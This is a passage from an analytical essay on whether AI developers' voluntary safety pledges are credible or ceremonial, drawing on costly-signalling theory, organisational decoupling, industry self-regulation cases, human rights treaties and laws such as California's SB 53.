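With these numbers, a refusal to sign is much more informative than a signature, as is usual when almost everyone signs. This holds only if committed companies rarely refuse. If they refuse as often as the others do, perhaps because they dislike the host government, a refusal should not change the observer's mind.

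### Tying hands and sinking costs

Political scientists adapted Spence's idea to threats between states, where a government has to convince an enemy that it is not bluffing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A leader can sink costs by spending money now, for instance on mobilising troops, or tie hands by threatening in public, so that voters will punish a retreat. Fearon called this punishment an audience cost. An honest leader loses nothing by tying hands, because voters punish only leaders who fail to carry out the threat.

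Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats the difference between sunk costs and tied hands as the difference between signalling and commitment. Money already spent may reveal what a government wants, but it does not change what the government would like to do next, whereas a future penalty does. A company's pledge is closer to tied hands than to cheap talk if somebody will punish the company for breaking it.

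A pledge's credibility depends partly on whether outsiders would notice a breach. Suppose a broken pledge costs a developer 400 in fines and lost customers, but outsiders catch only one breach in five. The expected penalty is 80, so an uncommitted developer that gains 100 from being believed will sign and then break its word. If outsiders catch one breach in three, the expected penalty rises to 133, and the same developer will either refuse to sign or sign and keep its word. If it keeps its word, the pledge has changed its conduct without showing whether it was committed to begin with.

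Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these distinctions gives four mechanisms. The developer examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for a developer |
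|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A gift to outside safety researchers |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, keeping the promise recovers some of it | A deposit that comes back if the company keeps its word |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | A ten-year contract to fund a testing institute |
| Tied hands (contingent cost) | Later | Yes, only breaking the promise triggers it | A contract that fines the company for a breach |

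Most real acts combine several of these costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is bomb shelters, which a government pays for now and gets some value back from if it goes to war. Instalment costs have a weakness, because the sender may stop paying them. OpenAI's delay in selling shares to the public is an instalment cost that it could stop paying in this way.

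Quek tested how believable people find each mechanism. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each person saw one mechanism at one price, on a scale from 0 ("costless") to 10 ("extremely costly"), and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
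|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a small cost raised belief no more than no cost did. Average belief fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, people take a half-hearted signal as a sign of weak resolve. Only reducible costs raised belief when the cost was small, perhaps because people could see that X would want its money back.

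Quek concludes that every mechanism can improve credibility when the cost is high. The evidence for instalments is weak, because chance alone would produce a rise like the one from 4.00 to 4.35 about 15% of the time. Comparisons between the mechanisms are weaker still. A signal that costs nothing should be equally believable under all four, yet the ratings in the first column run from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenarios must have moved people by more than a point. The rise within each row is more reliable evidence than any difference between rows.

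The ratings also measure only what people believe, and people can be wrong. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a threat with no sunk cost found it credible. If the public is as ready to believe pledges with no sunk cost, companies have good reason to keep signing them.

### A high price can reveal the wrong thing

A cost can reveal only that the sender is rich. In 1899 the American economist Thorstein Veblen called lavish spending of this kind conspicuous consumption. More generally, Spence notes in another footnote that the cost of a signal may vary with one ability and not another.

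Suppose a safety programme costs $50 million. That might ruin a small developer that cares a great deal about safety, while a giant that does not care could easily afford it. The programme would then separate developers by wealth, and an observer who read it as a sign of concern would trust the wrong company. The lost tax deduction was a poor test of Wolfe's donors for the same reason. Scaling the cost to the sender's means helps but does not solve the problem, because a rich company may also value the good opinion of regulators more.

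The phrase "costly signal" suggests that honest senders must suffer, an idea biologists have argued about for fifty years. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap that only a strong bird could survive. Other biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he thought vindicated Zahavi. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) quotes Grafen's conclusion that a trait which signals quality "must be a handicap".

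Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. In it, each extra bit of ornament burdens low-quality males more than high-quality males, and this difference keeps the signal honest. The signal does not need to be wasteful, and selection favours males that signal as efficiently as they can. They complain that researchers have spent decades measuring how much signals burden the animals that send them, which does not test the model.

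Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general case. An animal asks for some amount of a resource, z, and the receiver is willing to give an amount ẑ that depends on the animal's quality. Near ẑ, in the version where costs and benefits simply add up, an honest signaller's fitness has the form

w(z) = B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)² + smaller terms.

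Here B is the benefit from the resource, D is the fitness an honest animal gains or loses by signalling, and ε is any positive number. Asking for more or less than ẑ increases the squared term and so lowers fitness, which makes honesty stable. This is true whether D is a loss, zero or a gain.

In the worked example, the signal does not depend on the 30 that auditors cost a committed developer. The auditors might find faults that the developer was glad to fix, and leave it 20 better off. Accepting them would still separate committed developers from uncommitted ones, provided that auditors cost the uncommitted more than they could gain. Similarly, in Spence's job market, a higher bar than necessary improves the sorting "not one bit". To judge whether a company is committed to safety, an observer therefore needs to estimate what the same act would have cost an uncommitted company, rather than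 add up what this company sacrificed.

The algebra shows that free honest signals are possible, but not how often they arise. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, used computer simulations to compare handicaps with a "hybrid" outcome in which signals are honest only part of the time. Evolution was far more likely to reach the hybrid. The hybrid resembles the middle rows of the prestige table, where some uncommitted developers accept auditors and outsiders are right to trust acceptance, but not completely.

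### Why promises of restraint are harder to believe than threats

Most research on tied hands and sunk costs concerns threats, but a safety pledge is a reassurance, in which a powerful party says it will hold back. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states find reassurance systematically harder than coercion, for reasons that mostly carry over to companies.

Proving good intentions can put an honest sender at a disadvantage. A government that means its threat loses nothing by committing itself to carry it out, and the weapons it buys to prove the point will be useful if war comes. But a peaceful government that disarms to prove its good intentions becomes easier to attack. Some peaceful governments therefore don't disarm, which makes it easier for hostile ones to pass as peaceful. A careful AI developer that slows down alone may likewise fall behind a rival.

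Growing power also makes a state's intentions harder to judge. A weak state has good reason to cooperate while others could still stop its rise, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behaviour today is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation American observers could read as friendliness or as patience. Motives are easier to disguise, too, when a government wants trust. If it wanted concessions, it would gain by being frank about which issue it cares about most, but to win trust it will blame its bad behaviour on an issue that does not worry the other side.

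Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply Quek's four mechanisms to the question of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think sunk costs would fail, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one does. Trust would let either state avoid a preventive war, but the aggressive state would also get to dominate everyone else. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would accept. Instalment costs would fail for the same reason.

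The worked example assumed that V, the gain from being trusted, was 100 for both kinds of developer. An uncommitted developer may gain more, because it gets the lighter regulation and can also cut corners unobserved. If its V is 250, it will accept the resident auditors at a cost of 150 and match any donation that a committed developer would make. Unlike a donation of any size, the auditors can still separate the two if they stop the corner-cutting, because that brings the uncommitted developer's V back down towards 100.

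The evidence on whether audience costs make assurances credible is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for abandoning threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei which found that audience costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt that the costs would be large enough when the prize for breaking a promise is so great. Companies differ from states because the people to whom a developer makes safety pledges would bear the harm if it broke them, whereas voters may not mind if their government deceives a foreign rival.

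Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as money in escrow that a government would forfeit if it broke its word. Losing a deposit, unlike losing a reputation, doesn't depend on anyone being willing to get angry. But the deposit has to grow with the temptation to break the promise, and they warn that if AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today may seem trivial.

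## The case that AI safety pledges are ceremony

A pledge that requires little sacrifice doesn't reveal much about the company that signs it. Sceptics also argue that a developer that adopts a safety policy gains legitimacy and prestige, gives up almost nothing, and then builds and releases models much as it would have anyway.

A safety pledge can become ceremonial without anyone lying. Suppose governments and journalists praise a company for having a safety policy but cannot see whether staff follow it, and following it to the letter would delay a release. Managers who sincerely approve of the policy may then make one exception, and later another, and nobody outside will object. Sociologists use the term "ceremonial adoption" for cases where an organisation takes on a policy for the legitimacy it brings while its daily practice stays the same.

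### Why organisations adopt policies they do not follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why schools, hospitals and companies have so many departments, rules and programmes when researchers kept finding that people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. They argued that much of this formal structure exists because society expects it of any proper organisation, rather than because it helps to coordinate work, as the standard explanation held. Adopting the expected structure makes it easier for an organisation to raise money and gives it some protection when things go wrong, while omitting it looks negligent.

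One of their examples is the no-smoking sign, which a company needs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. Another is the econometric forecast, which managers can point to after a failure as proof that they were prudent, even if nobody read, understood or believed it.

Sometimes the expected policy gets in the way of an organisation's work. The organisation could refuse the policy or admit that it doesn't suit the work, but it would lose legitimacy either way. It could promise to reform, but that would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually find it more comfortable to keep both the policy and the practice and avoid comparing them. This gap between stated policy and actual conduct is called decoupling.

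Organisations maintain the gap between what they say and what they do in several ways. They state goals vaguely, so hospitals promise to treat patients rather than to cure them. They delegate work to professionals whom managers do not closely supervise, and they avoid collecting data on results. Above all, they minimise inspection or turn it into a formality, because a serious inspection would expose the gap. Outsiders often help, since accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments find it easier to accept credentials at face value. A government that has staged a signing ceremony has a similar reason not to check closely what the signatories did next.

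Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder for them to show that a high-school graduate was badly taught. An AI developer's customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but they have almost no way of telling how carefully the company tested it for dangerous abilities. If the theory is right, the company will manage its work on capability more tightly than its work on safety.

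The theory grew out of qualitative research on schools. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in the official structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things function. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good. Like Wolfe, they grant the participants' sincerity, so evidence of sincerity cannot refute them. Researchers can test whether practice follows policy, and they have done so in three settings that resemble AI pledges to different degrees.

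### Share buybacks that companies did not carry out

A share buyback programme is a company's written, board-approved policy to buy a stated number of its own shares. In the 1980s American investors wanted assurance that managers would return spare cash rather than spend it on building empires, and share prices usually rose when a company announced a buyback. But the programme sets no date for the purchases, so the company can buy only a few of the shares or none.

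Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990 these companies adopted 544 share buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Under their earlier plans, they had left an average of 57% of the authorised shares unbought. Westphal and Zajac had already studied long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to tie executives' pay to performance, and found that in 54% of cases the company never granted any shares.

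The gap was wider where the chief executive had more power over the board, for example by chairing it or by having been there longer than most directors. This fits the idea that managers wanted credit for the announcement without giving up control of the cash. The effect was small, though: companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average tended to buy about 0.4 percentage points fewer of the available shares each year, against an average of 9%. Companies also left more shares unbought if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had done so, or if they had previously failed to carry out an incentive plan. Westphal and Zajac infer that executives learn from experience that they can get away with not following through.

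There is also evidence that share prices rose even when companies announced buybacks they did not carry out. Investors rewarded these announcements although they had money at stake and could look up the purchases. The audience for AI pledges has much less information.

However, a company that buys back fewer shares than it announced may have meant to keep its promise, since the price may rise or the cash may run out. Westphal and Zajac accounted for companies' finances but could not observe their intentions. The finance professor David Ikenberry, quoted in *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), said that some companies announce programmes they never mean to pursue, but that this is rare and most programmes have sound economic motives. Both findings can be true if companies commonly did much less than they announced but few planned to fall short.

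### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a closer parallel, because its companies made public promises about the dangers of their products. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

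*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could enforce. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution levels. Companies chose their own targets, and one that used less office paper could in principle satisfy the requirement to reduce waste. Companies also graded themselves every year, and nobody outside had to check the grades. The industry association, whose approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

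King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than similar companies. Once in the programme, they improved no faster than companies outside it. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but this result was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so "no faster" is the safer conclusion. Over the same years the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could report a large and genuine reduction while doing no better than competitors that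 had promised nothing.

Later studies used other methods to account for companies choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme.

But the same two economists found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that the programme reduced accidents. One method gave a reduction of 69.3%, and another gave a smaller one of 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. Sceptics should take this seriously, because a programme with no penalties changed what happened inside the plants. Accidents may have fallen because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the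 harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, we would expect AI developers to keep promises to guard their models against theft more faithfully than promises to protect the public.

Outside checks did not noticeably reduce pollution either. From 2005 the association required members to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Perhaps the certifiers approved procedures that had little to do with how much a plant emitted. The auditors AI companies have promised to hire could make the same mistake if they check only that a safety process exists, not what it achieves.

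### The Business Roundtable statement

From 1997 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large American companies, held that companies exist principally to serve shareholders. In August 2019 it announced a new view, and 181 signatories committed themselves "to deliver value to all" of their stakeholders, including workers and communities.

A company that meant to change its purpose would normally ask its board. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that almost none of the signatories had done so. The State Financial Officers Foundation (2024), which attacks the statement for neglecting shareholders, says that 47 of the 48 companies that disclosed the information had not. In *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives did not think they were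 promising a major change, though they acknowledged that some may have believed their companies already treated everybody well. In a later review of company documents, they found that the companies continued to pay directors in ways that tied their interests to the share price.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked whether the signatories already behaved better than other companies. They compared 141 listed signatories in 2018 and 2020 with 3,961 other companies, weighted to resemble them in size, profitability and other respects. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule and paid a penalty. The gap was 14.3 points for labour rules and 10.8 for environmental rules. None of these gaps narrowed after the signing.

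Two years is a short time to turn round a large company, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. The results held when the researchers used two years before and after, but they cannot rule out a slower improvement. One point in the signatories' favour is that they were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024).

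The signatories gained prestige despite having worse records than their peers, because agencies that rate companies on social responsibility scored them higher. Raghunandan and Rajgopal explain the higher scores by their earlier finding that such ratings reflect how much a company discloses, not how well it complies.

The statement named no specific actions, so it was closer to an endorsement than a pledge. It compares well with the 2023 sentence on extinction risk but less well with a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December. Responsible Care is the better comparison for a safety framework, in which a developer sets its own thresholds.

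### The charge of safetywashing

Critics have accused AI developers of much the same thing. A year after the White House pledges of July 2023, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. He said that the companies had put together "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. He added that outsiders knew neither the results of the companies' red teaming nor exactly what they were testing for. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses developers' safety work, told Transformer that the promise to reward people for reporting flaws was so vague that a scheme could exclude many flaws in the models and still arguably comply. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations sustain decoupling partly through vague goals and missing data on results.

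Most of the 2026 criticisms are of a different kind. CeSIA and Anthony Aguirre, for example, object that the pledges lack enforcement, but a company might still keep an unenforced pledge. A critic who calls a pledge ceremony has to show that the company's practice stayed the same.

The broader accusation is usually called "safetywashing", after "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Adam Scholl used the word as the title of a 2022 essay on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. In this general sense, a developer safetywashes when it uses talk of safety to look more careful than it is.

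Ren and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly. They studied benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores, and found that scores on many benchmarks presented as measures of safety rise with a model's general capability and the computing power used to train it. A developer can therefore present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. This can happen without any pledge, and the fault may lie with whoever designed the test. It still matters for judging pledges, because a company that has promised to invest in safety could cite such scores as proof that it kept its promise.

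Sceptics of AI pledges also lack the comparison that made King and Lenox's study persuasive. Most leading American developers have signed at least one pledge, which leaves few similar companies that have signed none. If the signatories' safety work improves, sceptics can say it would have improved anyway, and that is hard to prove or disprove.

### How well the charge fits radical chic

Several features of Wolfe's account fit the sceptics' case. Developers gain prestige by signing in the company of presidents and prime ministers, and they publicise it. Signing costs them almost nothing relative to their means, although the testing that some pledges call for does cost money. Wolfe would also ask, as he did with the NAACP, whether they support the duller alternative. Technical standards bring no photographs with heads of state, so a developer that works just as hard on them is not doing so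 for the publicity.

Wolfe's socialites kept their servants and their duplexes. A developer's position depends on its computing power and its next model, and the companies that signed the White House accord likewise kept expanding their data centres. The Seoul commitments come closest to requiring a sacrifice, since the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but the signatories set those thresholds themselves.

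There is less evidence that companies join because others have joined. The White House signatories did act together, and no company would have wanted to be conspicuously absent. But a wish to follow others would not by itself explain why Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call weeks later.

The comparison with radical chic is weakest on who bears the consequences. The Bernsteins' guests were supporting somebody else's struggle, while developers promise to restrain themselves. If developers kept their pledges strictly, they would delay products and lose ground to rivals, and the public would get most of the benefit. Keeping a pledge would therefore be a greater sacrifice for a developer than writing a $300 cheque was for a guest on Park Avenue, and a sceptic cannot dismiss the pledge as concern for a distant cause.

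This difference also gives developers an option that the socialites did not have. A socialite who lost interest in the Panthers could only stop giving parties, and everyone noticed. A company can leave its promise on its website while its staff skip the tests. Under Wolfe's account, developers would openly abandon or rewrite their pledges once the pledges began to hurt. Under Meyer and Rowan's, they would keep the text and let the practice lapse, which is much harder to see from outside.

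## The case that cheap pledges can still bind

When a company stops keeping a promise, the text usually stays on its website, where reporters, employees and lawyers can read it. People who think pledges matter can accept everything the sceptics say about the day of signing, because they expect the promise to matter later, when the company wants to do something the text rules out. In Fearon's terms, the company has tied its hands, provided somebody is willing to punish a breach.

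An executive might sign a pledge only for the publicity, but a manager who wants to skip a test two years later would still have to consider who will quote the pledge back at the company.

### Why breaking a free promise can cost something

Critics find it easier to show that a developer is hypocritical than that it is reckless. Outsiders can rarely find out how dangerous a model is, but they can compare what a company said with what it did. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model's safety document some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google said that it was keeping them. The campaigners could make this accusation without proving that the model was dangerous. They would have had a much weaker complaint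 against a company that had signed nothing, so accusations of hypocrisy do the most damage to companies that promise the most.

Employees can also use the text of a pledge. An engineer who wants more time for testing can point out that the company told a government it would do the testing, which is harder for a manager to dismiss than a personal worry. Lisa Koep interviewed people who run corporate responsibility programmes in Britain, Ireland and the United States. According to Emerald Publishing's summary, she found that public statements prompted action inside companies, and one executive called them a "commitment device". Her interviewees' job is to make such statements, so they had reason to think well of them.

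Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that a gap between a company's words and its conduct can be useful. Aspirational talk, their term for statements about what an organisation would like to be, gives people inside and outside it a standard that it has not yet met, and the discomfort may push it to improve. Meyer and Rowan saw the same gap as stable and convenient for everybody. Both arguments are theoretical, and the difference between them is whether anybody keeps drawing attention to the gap. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), another conceptual article, describes how such talk can go wrong. Managers who talk mainly to persuade themselves attract scrutiny from their staff, and if they carry on regardless, the tension ends in disengagement.

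A pledge may also change what rivals expect of each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each decide whether to test a new model for a month or release it at once. If both test, each gains 10, because customers come to trust the technology. If both release at once, each gains 6. If only one tests, it gains 2 and its rival gains 8. Each developer does better by matching its rival's choice, so it should test only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test.

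Without a pledge, each developer might put the chance that the other will wait at a half, and both would release. Signing the same text in public lets each know the rule and know that the other knows it, which could lift their confidence above two thirds. A signature doesn't prove that a developer will wait, since one that plans to release at once also gains if its rival waits (8 instead of 6). But a developer that expects its rival to keep the pledge does best to keep it too, even without a penalty. If the gain from releasing alone were 12 instead of 8, each would do better to release whatever the other did, and a pledge without penalties would be useless. Outsiders don't know which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and the developers may not agree about it.

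### Rhetorical entrapment

The best-developed account of how pledges that are easy to make become hard to break comes from the European Union. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) asked why the EU agreed to admit the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe when most of its members had reasons not to.

In the early 1990s, only three of the Community's twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted to give the applicants an early and firm promise of membership. Poorer members expected to lose farm subsidies and regional funds to the newcomers, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. The applicants had almost no bargaining power. Most of them did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the EU, while the region accounted for no more than about 5% of the EU's external trade.

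The Eastern European applicants could quote forty years of speeches by the European Community's leaders. The Community's founding treaty allowed any European state to apply, and its leaders had regularly regretted the division of the continent. During the Cold War these statements required nothing of them, because the countries concerned could not apply. After 1989 the applicants took the statements literally. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, sided with them against the reluctant governments, telling those governments that it was no good making "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposing trade concessions on Monday.

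Opponents of enlargement could not reject the principle without rejecting the grounds of their own membership, so they made small concessions that seemed to have no consequences. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of joining, but kept blocking any promise by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister then said publicly that he trusted the French president's word. Around the same time, the Commission exceeded its instructions by writing the goal of membership into draft agreements, and no government formally objected. Each step made the next refusal more embarrassing. In 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten countries, all of which had joined by 2007.

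Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. It needs a clear standard that members can't easily reinterpret, and members who care about their standing in the group. It does not need anyone to change their mind. He found that the opponents still disliked enlargement and turned to the negotiations over money and voting rights to recover some of their losses. The main sign of entrapment is that opponents fell silent, but he acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that they did so out of concern for their credibility. The supporters also had interests of their own. Britain's Conservative government, for example, apparently hoped that a larger Community would be a looser one.

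The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* likewise reports that, in the more recent debate about admitting Ukraine and its neighbours, such rhetoric deepens the commitment of people already inclined to support enlargement but does not persuade sceptics.

AI developers have a better way to get out of a pledge than France had. Members of a community can escape one norm by appealing to another that the community accepts. The governments reluctant to admit new members tried this when they argued that enlargement would weaken integration among the existing ones, but Germany wanted both, so the argument had little success. A developer that wants to drop a safeguard can say that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead, which is itself an argument about safety. Campaigners would find it hard to shame a company that gives that reason, especially if some campaigners half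 believe it.

### What happened when governments signed human rights texts

In 1975 the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki Final Act with Western governments. The Soviet government wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and in return it promised to respect human rights, though few people expected it to. But the agreement provided for a meeting two years later to review how the signatories had carried it out.

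*Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) describes how activists used the Helsinki Final Act. In 1976 Soviet dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor their own government's compliance. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 drew attention to how daily life contradicted the country's laws and the agreement it had signed. The authorities arrested many of the monitors. In response, Americans founded Helsinki Watch, with $400,000 from the Ford Foundation, to report on abuses before the next review meeting, in Madrid in 1980. It sent researchers to Eastern Europe, lobbied diplomats and made the prisoners familiar to newspaper readers. One report's cover paired a photograph of Yuri Orlov, the Moscow group's leader, smiling before his arrest in 1977 with one of him looking weary in exile seven years later.

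Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, draws on official and unofficial sources to argue that the Final Act gave opposition movements a common platform and undermined one-party rule, and so contributed significantly to the changes of 1989. He does not dismiss other causes. But he studied one region at one time, and it is impossible to test whether Soviet economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would have been enough without the Final Act. Even on his account, the promise took some fourteen years to have its full effect, and people who invoked it went to prison.

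In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) looked for the same effect in 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state's repression every year on a five-point scale, mostly from the US State Department's annual reports. They also counted how many of six core United Nations treaties the state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. They then estimated how repression varied with ratifications and memberships, controlling for wealth, trade, democracy, population and the state's past record.

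States that had ratified more treaties repressed their citizens no less, and in most calculations somewhat more. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the link between ratification and worse repression shrank by half and lost statistical significance, so it is safer to conclude only that states with more ratifications were no better. States whose citizens belonged to more international organisations repressed less in every version of the analysis.

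Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this combination a "paradox of empty promises". Governments sign for legitimacy and carry on as before, but their signatures help make human rights a norm that activists can use against any government. The statistics support this only indirectly, because the analysis treats treaties and memberships as separate factors and does not test whether activists achieve more in countries that have signed. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think the pressure works on governments "whether they have ratified the treaties or not". If that is right, AI pledges might matter mainly by establishing what a responsible developer does, and Meta's absence from the Paris Call would protect it less than it might hope.

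The finding about treaties may also result from how monitors rate governments. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argues that monitoring groups have grown stricter over time, so a government whose conduct hasn't changed gets a worse report. Using data that correct for this, he found that ratification is associated with greater respect for human rights. But governments that already intended to behave better may be more likely to ratify.

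*Transnational dynamics of human rights violation and protection* (Thomas, 2014), a lecture reviewing the later research, describes a large study of five treaties by Beth Simmons. Simmons found that ratification brought significant improvements in partly democratic states with independent courts. It made no significant difference in established democracies, which mostly behaved well already, and other researchers found that the most repressive states did not improve. If AI pledges follow this pattern, they should do most to restrain developers that are tempted to break them but that reporters, courts and their own staff can hold to account.

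### From Seoul to statute

In AI, too, a voluntary promise came before a legal duty. Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Like the Helsinki Final Act, the Seoul text set a date for comparing the promise with the result. About a dozen developers had published a framework by spring 2025.

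In July 2025 independent experts appointed by the European Commission finished a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. Doing so is one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

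California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, or retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

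A text that a company once wrote voluntarily can become the standard by which the state judges it. But the company still decides what the text contains, so a developer that promises only to "consider" the risks, instead of promising precise thresholds, gives the attorney general very little to enforce.

The pledges came before the laws, but they may not have caused them. The EU's member governments gave the AI Act final approval on the day of the Seoul announcement. The act already required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the companies' frameworks could have influenced only the details in the code. California's legislators had also started before Seoul. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to have written safety protocols.

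The evidence for some influence is better in California. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks as good practice, and that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and others were already doing. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest models without regard to how people used them. That bill would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 left those out and kept the part that companies had already promised. The voluntary frameworks probably made a law easier to pass and helped shape its contents, but it is much less likely that they created the wish to legislate.

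### When a broken promise is a deceptive practice

Some existing laws can apply to a pledge even if no legislature has written that pledge into law. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has judged whether a company deceived consumers by asking whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and to affect their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, so outsiders' inability to know executives' intentions matters less here than in the rest of the argument about sincerity.

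Companies have learned from their privacy policies that breaking a public promise can be expensive. The FTC charged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. Facebook settled in 2011 without paying a fine and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order. A first deception of this kind usually leads to an order, and the large penalties come if the company then disobeys it.

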